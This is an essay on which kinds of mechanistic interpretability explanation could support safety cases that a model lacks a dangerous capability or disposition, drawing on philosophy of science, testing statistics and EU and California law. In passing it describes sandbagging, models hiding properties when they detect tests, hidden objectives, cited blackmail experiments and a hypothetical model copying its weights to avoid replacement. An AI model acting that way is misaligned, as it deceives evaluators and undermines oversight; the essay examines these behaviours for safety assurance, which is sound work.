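# What Standard of Mechanistic Explanation Is Sufficient for Safety Assurance?

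## What does it mean to say that a model lacks a dangerous capability or disposition?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of the interest in it comes from safety. The developer of a large AI model would like to say that the model cannot help someone build a weapon, or that it has no hidden objective that it would pursue when nobody was checking. Testing the model's answers gives only limited support for these claims. Studying its internal computations might give more, but how much more depends on what counts as an explanation. Some researchers stop once they have found the parts of the network that a behaviour depends on. Others want a simpler model that reproduces the behaviour, an algorithm that matches the network under causal tests, or an algorithm that a person can follow. Which of these is good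 enough for safety depends on the claim it has to support, and the claim that a model "can't do that" is ambiguous.

### Networks, and looking inside them

A neural network is a large arithmetic function that passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network's outputs on example data come closer to the desired ones. In a language model, the input is text split into words and word fragments called tokens, and the output is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

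The engineers have every weight and know every operation, but they still may not know why the model answered as it did. Similarly, they could have a printout of a computer's memory and still not understand the program it was running.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Unlike its weights, they change from input to input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as a city's name or a line of French. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. They check such a claim with interventions, which means changing an activation and seeing what happens to the output. If a chatbot stops refusing harmful requests when a researcher sets one group of activations to zero, then its refusals depended on that group, at least for the requests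 tested.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top-level claim might be that a company can offer a model as a coding assistant without an unacceptable risk of attacks on infrastructure. This claim is supported by smaller claims that together would make it true, which might include that the model cannot find and exploit serious software flaws, or that a monitor would catch it if it tried. An explanation of the network's internals is normally evidence for a claim about the model itself, and the hard cases are claims that the model lacks a capability or disposition.

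### Three claims that sound alike

It helps to start with a case where we know the model's behavior on every input. Suppose a small network is trained to add two whole numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130 and the right answer is 17. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network is right on every pair except (41, 87), where the right answer is 15. Its accuracy is 12,768 out of 12,769, or 99.992%. We will call this the exception example.

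An evaluator who knows nothing of the bad pair tests 1,000 different pairs at random. The chance that the bad pair is among them is 1,000 in 12,769, about 8%. The other 92% of the time the evaluator gets a perfect score. (With so small a network the evaluator could of course run all 12,769 pairs and be done. The example is useful only if one pretends that this is impossible, as it really is for a language model.)

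After a perfect score, the evaluator might make any of three claims. The first, "we saw no failure", is true but covers only the 1,000 pairs tested. The second, that failures in use are rarer than 1 in 10,000, happens to be true if users choose all pairs equally often, since the actual rate is then 1 in 12,769. But it is badly false if some user repeatedly enters 41 and 87, the pair the network gets wrong. The third, that the network cannot get a sum wrong, is false.

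In symbols, let *f* be the model and *B* the set of bad outputs. Let *T* be the inputs in the test, *D* the distribution of inputs in use, and *X* a stated range of inputs. Then the statements are:

- observation: for every *x* in *T*, *f*(*x*) is not in *B*;
- rate: for *x* drawn from *D*, the probability that *f*(*x*) is in *B* is at most *p*;
- absence: for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is not in *B*.

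The absence claim implies the other two if *T* and *D* stay inside *X*. Neither of them implies the absence claim, which a single input can refute. Because language models' outputs involve chance, the absence claim for them becomes that the probability of a bad output is below some small number for every *x* in *X*. Each *x* may have to be a whole conversation, including whatever the model reads from its tools.

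The claim "the model cannot do it" has no definite meaning until someone specifies *X*, the set of inputs it covers. The sets that matter are enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and real prompts are far longer.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model can do given some input, prompt or modest further training. A disposition is what it tends to do under certain conditions, whether or not they have arisen yet. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which providers can use to show compliance with EU law, makes much the same distinction. It lists capabilities such as offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning and the ability to evade human oversight, and separately lists "propensities" such as misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and collusion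 with other AI systems.

A model can have a dangerous capability without a disposition to use it, and vice versa. A chatbot that declines every question about nerve agents, but answers them after an afternoon of extra training, has the capability but, in ordinary use, no disposition to exercise it. A model that tries to copy its own weights to an outside server whenever it reads that a newer model will replace it, but gets the commands wrong each time, has the disposition without the capability.

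A claim that a model lacks a capability also covers different cases from a claim that it lacks a disposition. A model lacks a capability if it fails at the task with every prompt, with every set of tools and after any modification within some budget of further training. It lacks a disposition if, as deployed, it does not tend towards the behaviour in any situation where the condition holds. Those situations include some that nobody has been in and that a test may not be able to imitate.

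It is much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because a single success proves the capability. Repeated failures may mean only that the evaluators did not try hard enough (under-elicitation) or that the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Samwald and colleagues' code commits developers to minimising both, including by fine-tuning the model and giving it better tools, and to trying at least as hard to elicit the behaviour as the relevant misusers could. This last condition sets a limit on *X*. It supports the claim that nobody with those misusers' resources could get the behaviour out of the model, which is weaker than the claim that the model cannot produce it, but probably more useful.

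### Dispositions that never show

Philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes to have a disposition, and their counterexamples to the obvious definition apply surprisingly well to the safety problem. On that definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if struck. If this definition were right, we could in principle test for a disposition simply by bringing about C and seeing whether the object does M.

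C. B. Martin's counterexample is the electro-fink, a device connected to a live wire that cuts the current the moment a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, meaning that it is disposed to conduct when touched, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact, so that testing the wire would reveal a disposition it did not have before.

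In Mark Johnston's example, a fragile glass in careful packing does not break when struck. The packing masks the glass's fragility without changing the glass. Alexander Bird calls this kind of interference an antidote, after the drug that keeps a patient alive without making the poison any less poisonous. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) distinguishes an antidote from a fink, which removes the disposition's causal basis before that basis can finish producing its effect. An antidote leaves the basis intact and interferes with the surrounding conditions.

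Masking describes neural networks better than finking does. A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during a test, so a true fink would have to sit outside the model, in serving software that swapped in a different model whenever an evaluator logged on. Masking can occur within the model itself. Safety training may leave the mechanism for a harmful answer in place and add something that blocks it, and a cleverly worded prompt can then remove the block. A model that holds back when it detects signs of a test masks its capability or disposition specifically during evaluation.

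An argument in Handfield and Bird's (2007) *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* suggests an objection to describing models this way. They argue that an agent's contrary dispositions can't be said merely to mask a straightforward disposition to follow a rule when some of the interference is intrinsic to the agent and more or less permanent. They are discussing an old puzzle about rule-following, but the point also applies to models. If the refusal mechanism is a permanent part of the weights, perhaps the model isn't disposed to help with weapons. A safety case depends much more on whether the blocking mechanism can fail, and under what circumstances, than on whether we call what it blocks a disposition.

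One remedy is to write those circumstances into the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Choi and Gundersen with the reply that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, rather than simply when struck. A developer could similarly claim that a model does not do M in condition C, with or without signs of a test and with or without its refusal training. This is good practice, but Bird objects that nobody can complete the list, because there may be indefinitely many antidotes, and identifying them all would take knowledge of the mechanism by which the disposition works. Bird is concerned with laws of nature, but the objection is also a strong philosophical argument for looking inside the model.

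Lewis's own repair supports the same conclusion. On his account, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would, if it lasted long enough, combine with the stimulus to cause the response. Exact duplicates under the same laws therefore have the same dispositions, whatever their surroundings. If that is right, two copies of the same weights have the same dispositions even if one is being tested and the other is in use, and the weights are the right place to look for those dispositions. But the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Lewis's repair handles finks much better than masks.

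Some dispositions may also fail to show even when nothing interferes. Hájek argues in *Minkish dispositions* that a thing can have a disposition and might still not display it in response to the right stimulus. A chatbot, for example, can answer the same question differently each time, so testers may need to repeat even the right input many times.

The exception example requires none of this. The model is always disposed to get 41 + 87 wrong, and this goes unnoticed simply because nobody has entered those two numbers.

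### What a clean test record establishes

Statistics can put an upper bound on the failure rate even when no failures have been seen. If failures occur independently with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After a hundred patients without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

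By this rule, ten thousand clean trials of an AI model bound its failure rate at 0.03%, which is compatible with 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials, and the result is still only a bound on a rate. In the exception example, 1,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.3%, which is correct, since the real rate is about 0.008%, but the bad pair still exists. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the evaluator would have to test 95% of all pairs.

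The bound also assumes that the trials resemble use. Evaluators who search for failures with adversarial prompts may well find more of them, but they are no longer sampling from *D*, so finding none does not establish the 3/*n* bound. Users also change, and an attacker who learns about the bad pair can raise the failure rate in use to 100% without altering the network.

Behavioural evaluation also relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same under test as it does elsewhere. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) centres its argument on this assumption. A model that conceals a property during evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had it. The paper cites experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with instructions, and in which models distinguished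 test settings from real ones.

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the model would be certain to pass every test with or without one, then by Bayes' rule a clean record leaves the figure at 10%, however many tests it includes. But perfect concealment is a strong assumption. If a model with a hidden objective would slip up once in every 1,000 tests on average, it would get through 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, and a clean record would lower the evaluator's 10% to roughly half a per cent. Passing tests is therefore evidence against a hidden objective unless the model could conceal it perfectly, and how well a model could conceal something is itself a question about its capabilities.

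Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and can put bounds on bias or robustness. They think that showing the absence of hidden objectives or deception also requires evidence from inside the model, and that this evidence is not yet sufficient. They would still add some of it to the testing that outside evaluators already do by voluntary agreement with developers. They consider the objection that probabilistic evidence is enough in aviation and medicine, and reply that engineers know comparatively well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which these products operate. That seems right, at least for the largest models, because no one has a comparable list of the ways a language model can go wrong.

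### What the law asks developers to show

Seth and Sankarapu go further and say that governments now require evidence of exactly these absences. The legal texts are more modest than that.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which came into force in August 2025, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Under the code from Samwald and colleagues, a provider estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for factors such as under-elicitation. It must then justify this judgement in detail in a report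 to the EU's AI Office, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This report is very nearly a safety case whose top-level claim is that the risk is acceptable, which is closer to a rate claim than to an absence claim.

California's SB-53 mainly requires disclosure. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the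 model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. These provisions do not require developers to prove that a model lacks a capability or a hidden objective.

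Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this. They distinguish what satisfies a statute from what an outsider could verify, and they accept that a company may meet the letter of the law by vouching for itself. Their criticism applies better to what people infer from the resulting documents.

One provision of SB-53 bears directly on the wording of such documents. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that writes "our tests found no sign of this capability" is reporting an observation, and its test results support that statement. If it chooses to write "the model does not have this capability", it is claiming that the capability is absent, and a clean test record is not enough to support that claim.

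## What do philosophers require of a mechanistic explanation?

Tests alone rarely show that a model lacks a capability or disposition, so the next step is to try to explain how the model works. Philosophers of science have worked for some thirty years on what such an explanation needs to contain. The new mechanists, a group of these philosophers, studied biology and neuroscience and concluded that scientists in those fields mostly explain things by describing mechanisms. People who study neural networks have borrowed the word and, more recently, some of the philosophy. The borrowed standards are useful for distinguishing a real explanation from a false or superficial one, but much less useful for deciding whether an explanation has left out something dangerous, because philosophers wrote them for investigators who already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain.

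### Parts and what they do

The new mechanists reject the older view that scientists explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* recounts. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) point out in *Thinking About Mechanisms* that neurobiology and molecular biology have few universal laws, if any. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding, bending or opening. For example, when a nerve signal reaches the end of a neuron, the spreading charge repels a positively charged section of a protein in the cell membrane. That section rotates and opens a pore, sodium flows in, and the voltage inside the cell rises.

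A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. An arrow from A to B leaves a gap if the biologist who drew it can't say what activity it stands for. Machamer and colleagues call a description with gaps a sketch. Their example is the biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins, which covered the energy supply and the site of assembly but had no step that put the amino acids in order. A schema is abstract but has no gaps, so a biologist can fill in the details with known parts and activities.

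A mechanistic explanation can have no gaps without going all the way down to physics. Descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" at whatever parts researchers in a field consider unproblematic, which for molecular biologists means molecules and ions. For a neural network, the obvious place to stop is the arithmetic on activations, and the difficulty is finding larger parts that make that arithmetic understandable.

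William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how scientists identify the parts of a mechanism, a process that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* compares to reverse engineering. The main strategies in their account are decomposition, or breaking the overall task into simpler operations, and localization, or assigning each operation to a part that performs it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies these strategies to deep networks and adds an optional stage of recomposition, in which researchers put the parts back together in a model to see how they produce the behaviour. Bechtel and Richardson regard decomposition and localization as rules of thumb. Both strategies can fail when the parts of a system interact so heavily that no part performs a distinct operation, and a trained network is not guaranteed to be free of this problem.

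### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Many new mechanists take their account of causation from the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. A barometer's reading predicts storms but doesn't cause them, because turning the needle by hand wouldn't change the weather. Woodward also requires explanatory generalisations to be invariant, meaning that they would continue to hold under at least some interventions, though not necessarily all. For example, the generalisation that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it explains the spring's length, even though it fails when the weight is heavy enough to ruin the spring. The investigator decides how wide the range of interventions should be.

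Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) extends this idea from causes to components. Under Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability, a part X is a component in the mechanism for some behaviour of a whole S if two conditions hold:

- bottom-up: some intervention on what X does would change the behaviour of S;
- top-down: some intervention on the behaviour of S would change what X does.

Damaging a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at navigating a maze, and putting a healthy rat in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus, so the hippocampus is a component in the mechanism for navigation. Stopping a man's heart would also stop him from reciting a list of words, but reciting the words leaves his heart beating much as before, so the heart is a background condition of his verbal memory rather than a component.

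In the exception example, a network adds two numbers modulo 113 correctly on every pair but (41, 87). Suppose the error comes from one extra unit, whose activation is zero on every other pair and which pushes the answer away from 15 on that one. By Craver's criterion, this unit isn't part of the mechanism by which the network adds correctly. It meets the bottom-up condition, since forcing it on would spoil other sums. (Deleting it, which is the more common experiment, would change none of the 12,768 correct answers.) But it fails the top-down condition, because it stays at zero on every pair the network gets right. Excluding the unit seems correct, as it does nothing to help the network add, but it is also the part of the network that a safety case would most need to mention.

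Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter object that nothing can meet the top-down condition if "intervention" has Woodward's strict meaning. A whole can't change unless some of its parts change too, so anything that alters the rat's navigating also alters parts of the rat directly, rather than through the navigating. They call such interventions fat-handed. An intervention that changes two things directly can't show whether one affects the other. They suggest using this inseparability of whole and parts to identify components.

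Craver has a simpler reply, which Franklin-Hall (2016) sets out in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* before criticising it. On this reply, intervening on the behaviour of the whole just means setting the conditions that start it, as an experimenter does by putting the rat in the maze. For a neural network this means changing the input, which is easy and involves nothing mysterious. But most activations in a network respond in some way to a change of input, so a great many things then satisfy the top-down condition.

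Franklin-Hall objects that the mechanists' standards let in bad explanations. She considers a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitter when exposed to it, and imagines three flawed rivals to the textbook account. One includes a vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the process but has no effect on it. Another describes every atom. The most troublesome divides the neuron from end to end into four chunks and describes a sequence in which each chunk changes the next and the last releases the neurotransmitter. This description is true, and the relations in it are causal. The chunks also satisfy both of Craver's conditions, because interfering with a chunk changes the neuron's output and stimulating the neuron changes each chunk.

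Franklin-Hall finds that Craver's other tests for a good part don't exclude quarter-neurons either. Different instruments can detect their properties, experimenters can manipulate them, they exist in healthy cells, and the properties that matter to the neuron's behaviour are about as stable as the behaviour itself. She thinks that insisting on the parts that competent scientists use would only describe what scientists do, without explaining why it is right. She concludes that the mechanists' account of explanation is incomplete, not that it is mistaken.

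Anyone can divide an eighty-layer language model just as arbitrarily, into four blocks of twenty layers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in effect reply to this problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They deny that a network has one true decomposition for researchers to discover, and they would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a long learned list. Depending on its settings, it may find one broad feature or several narrower ones in the same place. Researchers often treat this as a failure to find the real features, but Williams and colleagues think that different divisions may suit different purposes.

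This answer is sensible, and it rules out the four blocks, which don't help anyone predict anything. But it also means an explanation can be a good one for steering a model's tone while dividing the network too coarsely to reveal something like the extra unit.

### True accounts and intelligible ones

In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that proteins form directly on the DNA double helix, with amino acids fitting into holes along it. The idea made it easy to see how a cell could put amino acids in the right order, but it was wrong. Machamer and colleagues use it to show that an explanation can make something intelligible without being correct. They distinguish descriptions of how a thing possibly, plausibly and actually works. In his book, Craver separates this distinction from the one between sketches and complete descriptions. A description of how a thing possibly works may have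 no gaps and still be false, and a sketch may be true as far as it goes.

A further requirement is meant to exclude models that merely fit the data. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to the mechanism's components, activities or organisation, and the dependencies among the variables plausibly correspond to causal relations among those parts. One of their examples concerns people who wag their two index fingers in alternation and gradually speed up. At a certain speed, the fingers switch to moving in step. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model is an equation that predicts this switch, but its variables don't stand for any parts of the nervous system, so on this view it describes the switch without explaining it.

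Chirimuuta (2014) argues in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* that the mapping requirement fits computational neuroscience badly. Neuroscientists find some computations in many different brain regions, such as dividing one neuron's response by the total activity of its neighbours. The cellular machinery may differ between regions, and the explanation for the computation may be that it uses information efficiently, rather than how the cells carry it out. The requirement also needs some limit on what counts as a correspondence, since philosophers have long argued that with enough freedom one can map almost any computation onto almost any system.

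Explaining how a system works is different from ruling out its failures, which is a problem for safety assurance. A table listing the exception network's answer to all 12,769 pairs reproduces its behaviour perfectly but explains nothing, since the table's rows don't correspond to parts of the network. Franklin-Hall calls this a global model, one that treats the system as a black box, and mechanists agree that global models don't explain. Yet anyone with the table could look up 41 and 87 and see the error, while someone who read an excellent mechanistic explanation of how the network adds might not learn that there was one. No such table is possible for a large language model, which is why people want an explanation instead.

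The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help show where the error can go unnoticed. The computational level describes what a system computes and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level describes the physical machinery. For the exception network, "it adds modulo 113" is a computational-level description, and it is false for one pair of inputs. People who start at this level tend to describe what the training was for, then look for an algorithm that does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers have the implementation level but lack the other two.

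Craver and Bechtel disagree about what an explanation is. In terms that both take from Wesley Salmon, Craver holds an ontic view, on which the explanation is the mechanism itself, and papers and diagrams only describe it. Bechtel holds an epistemic view, on which a mechanism explains nothing until someone represents it in a way that helps people understand. Taken literally, the ontic view has the odd consequence that every neural network's developer has had a full explanation of it on disk since training ended, even though nobody can read it. If understanding were all that mattered, the epistemic view would accept an account as wrong as Gamow's, but Bechtel also wants explanations to be accurate.

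An explanation used in a safety case must be accurate. It is less clear that a person must understand it, since a computer might check a claim about a network that no human could follow in detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be both accurate and understandable to people. They worry about "alien concepts" that a network uses but people could never grasp. They conjecture that few of these matter to how networks behave, but acknowledge that they give no argument for this.

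### Which norms interpretability researchers have adopted

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the most explicit definition of a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the surrounding software that picks the tokens and runs the tools. An ontic explanation, in their usage, refers only to things that exist. "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it" is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without a gap. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten" is ontic but gives no steps. A falsifiable explanation is one that some possible experiment could refute. The definition doesn't cover what makes one valid explanation better than another, such as simplicity.

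The model-level condition limits how useful these explanations are for a safety case. Evaluators usually test a model together with its prompts and tools, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation of the network alone may not account for the combined system's behavior. Ten copies of a model working together could have a capability that no explanation of a single copy would include.

Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than the usual one. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also gets the intermediate steps right. Let *x*ᵢ be the model's activations at layer *i* and *s*ᵢ the activations that the explanation predicts there. The explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that *s*ᵢ closely matches *x*ᵢ at every layer, for inputs drawn from a data distribution *D*.

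This adds something like Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, which the table of 12,769 answers fails. But the definition depends on *D* and on how close the match has to be. If *D* gives every pair equal weight, an explanation that ignores the extra unit is wrong on less than 0.01% of the distribution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right precision depends on the purpose, and that guarantees about a critical system may require more precision than crude steering does.

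The four standards that researchers apply to networks all have counterparts in philosophy. Finding the parts that a behaviour depends on is what Bechtel and Richardson call localization. Deleting a part and watching the output tests Craver's bottom-up condition, though researchers often don't test his top-down one. Building a simpler model that reproduces the behaviour corresponds to recomposition. If researchers check only the simpler model's outputs, they can show only that it is behaviourally faithful, and it may be no more than a how-possibly account of the original network.

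A researcher can apply several of these standards to one explanation. Causal abstraction requires interventions on the network and on a simpler algorithm to have matching effects, so it combines Woodward's interventions with the mapping requirement. Williams and colleagues see it as a formal version of their pluralism, since it allows a high-level description and a low-level one to be right about the same network. An algorithm that a person can follow belongs at Marr's algorithmic level and meets the demand for intelligibility.

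### The phenomenon comes first

All of these norms assume that someone has already decided what to explain. Machamer and colleagues define a description of a mechanism as a description of the mechanism for some phenomenon. Craver's conditions refer to "the behaviour" of the whole. Williams and colleagues say that discovering a mechanism typically starts with identifying and characterising the phenomenon. Franklin-Hall writes that "no behavior is delivered to us by the world". We have to pick out a behaviour before there can be a fact about which parts are components, and even then there may not be one.

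A textbook can explain how the heart pumps blood without saying what a potassium overdose would do to it, and nobody would call the explanation defective. Similarly, researchers could explain, correctly and without gaps, how a language model writes computer programs and still not mention a mechanism that makes it insert a security flaw when a particular company's name appears in its input. That mechanism would be inactive in all the cases they set out to explain.

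Craver and David Kaplan argue that adding detail improves a mechanistic explanation only if the detail is relevant. They determine relevance by stating the phenomenon as a contrast, asking why one outcome occurred rather than another. An explanation is complete, relative to that contrast, if it includes everything that makes a difference between the two outcomes. This answers critics who accused the new mechanists of holding that more detail always improves an explanation, a view that conflicts with the way scientists simplify. Craver had already denied holding that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists omit details for good practical reasons.

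This is a good answer to the critics, but it makes the safety problem worse, because omitting the extra unit can now count as good practice. The unit makes no difference to the exception network's answer to 60 + 70, so a complete explanation of why the network answers 17 rather than 18 can leave it out.

A mechanist could choose a different contrast and ask why the network gives the right answer on every one of the 12,769 pairs, rather than the wrong answer on at least one. A complete answer would have to cover everything that could produce an error on any pair, including the extra unit, and anyone who tried to write it would discover that the network gets at least one pair wrong. So the contrastive norm can express what a safety case needs. Choosing the contrast in effect specifies *X*, the range of inputs that an absence claim covers.

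The norm gives researchers no way to tell whether they have met it. To know which details make the difference between no failures and one failure, they need to know how the network could fail, which is what the explanation was meant to reveal. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, makes a similar complaint about mechanists in general, who ask for all the relevant features of a mechanism without specifying how anyone could demonstrate that they have them all. Baetu's remedy is to build a mathematical model of the proposed mechanism and simulate it to see whether the mechanism is sufficient to produce the phenomenon. This test would expose Zamecnik's missing step but not the extra unit, because a simulation of the adding mechanism alone produces all 12,768 correct answers.

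Robert Cummins's account of functional analysis, from the 1970s, looks more promising because it starts from capacities. It explains a system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how their organised exercise amounts to the complex one. A factory's capacity to make bicycles, for example, breaks down into capacities to cut, weld and paint, exercised in a certain order. Philosophers often complain that the account is too permissive, since it applies to any capacity, whether or not that capacity is the system's function. It applies to the heart's capacity to make a thumping noise as well as its capacity to pump. For safety this is an advantage, because most of the worrying capacities are ones that nobody intended.

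The analysis can also suggest capacities other than the one being explained. A factory that can cut and weld steel tubes for bicycles can probably make bed frames. If researchers find that a model writes secure code by tracing where a program's inputs go and identifying which ones the program doesn't check, they have good reason to suspect that the model can also find flaws to exploit, and they know what to test next.

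But inference in this direction only adds capacities to the list. The analysis of bicycle-making covers the machines that make bicycles, not whatever is in a locked room at the back of the factory. To conclude that the factory can't make rifles, an inspector would need an inventory of all its machines and a way to rule out every arrangement of them that could make rifles, and no analysis of a single capacity provides either.

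## What does locating a behaviour in part of a network show?

Researchers can look for the parts of a neural network that a behaviour depends on without first listing all the network's parts. Bechtel and Richardson call this localization. It can give good evidence that a part contributes to a behaviour. A developer would also like to conclude that removing the part has made the behaviour impossible, or that monitoring the part will always detect it. Localization supports neither claim, because other parts of the network may be able to produce the same behaviour.

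### Probing, ablation and patching

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network turns this total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

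A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property of the input from the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a researcher who runs a model on texts labelled positive or negative, records the activations at layer 12, and fits a weighted sum of them that predicts the label. If the probe is right about 92% of new texts, then layer 12 contains information about sentiment, but the model may not use it. They cite probes that read words' parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers erased the information these probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but that researchers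 still need to be careful about what they conclude from it.

Ablation removes a part by overwriting its output while the network runs. The replacement may be zeros, the part's average output, or its output on unrelated text (resample ablation). The choice of replacement can change the result. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found a head in a small model that was raising the score of the correct next token, yet replacing its output with zeros could raise that score further.

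Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one part, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that part's activation with the stored one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the part matters for recalling where landmarks are. Patching is also called an interchange intervention, and causal abstraction depends on it.

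People often describe the results in terms of necessity and sufficiency. For a part *S*, a range of inputs *X* and a set of bad outputs *B*, the strict definitions are:

- necessity: for every *x* in *X*, the network without *S* gives no output in *B*;
- sufficiency: copying *S*'s activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't makes the behaviour appear, with the rest of the network in place.

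A developer who removes *S* and declares the model safe is assuming that *S* is strictly necessary, meaning that the behaviour cannot occur without it. Experiments usually show something weaker. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) calls a part necessary if removing it reliably damages the behaviour. That definition is reasonable for research, but it allows the behaviour to survive the removal.

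### What each kind of evidence permits

Joshi and colleagues use a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about networks. They say evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

- Association: a researcher finds that a pattern of activations predicts which prompts the model refuses. It follows that refusal is readable from that layer. It doesn't follow that the layer produces refusals, because something earlier in the network might cause both the pattern and the refusal.
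- Intervention: the researcher changes the pattern, and the model refuses more or less often. It follows that changing this layer changes refusals on the prompts tested. It doesn't follow that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals).
- Counterfactual: the researcher takes one prompt on which a jailbreak worked and establishes that the model would have refused if the pattern had been different. This is a conclusion about that run, and it doesn't extend to other prompts without further assumptions.

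In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Around half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, for example by describing a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. The team attributes this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

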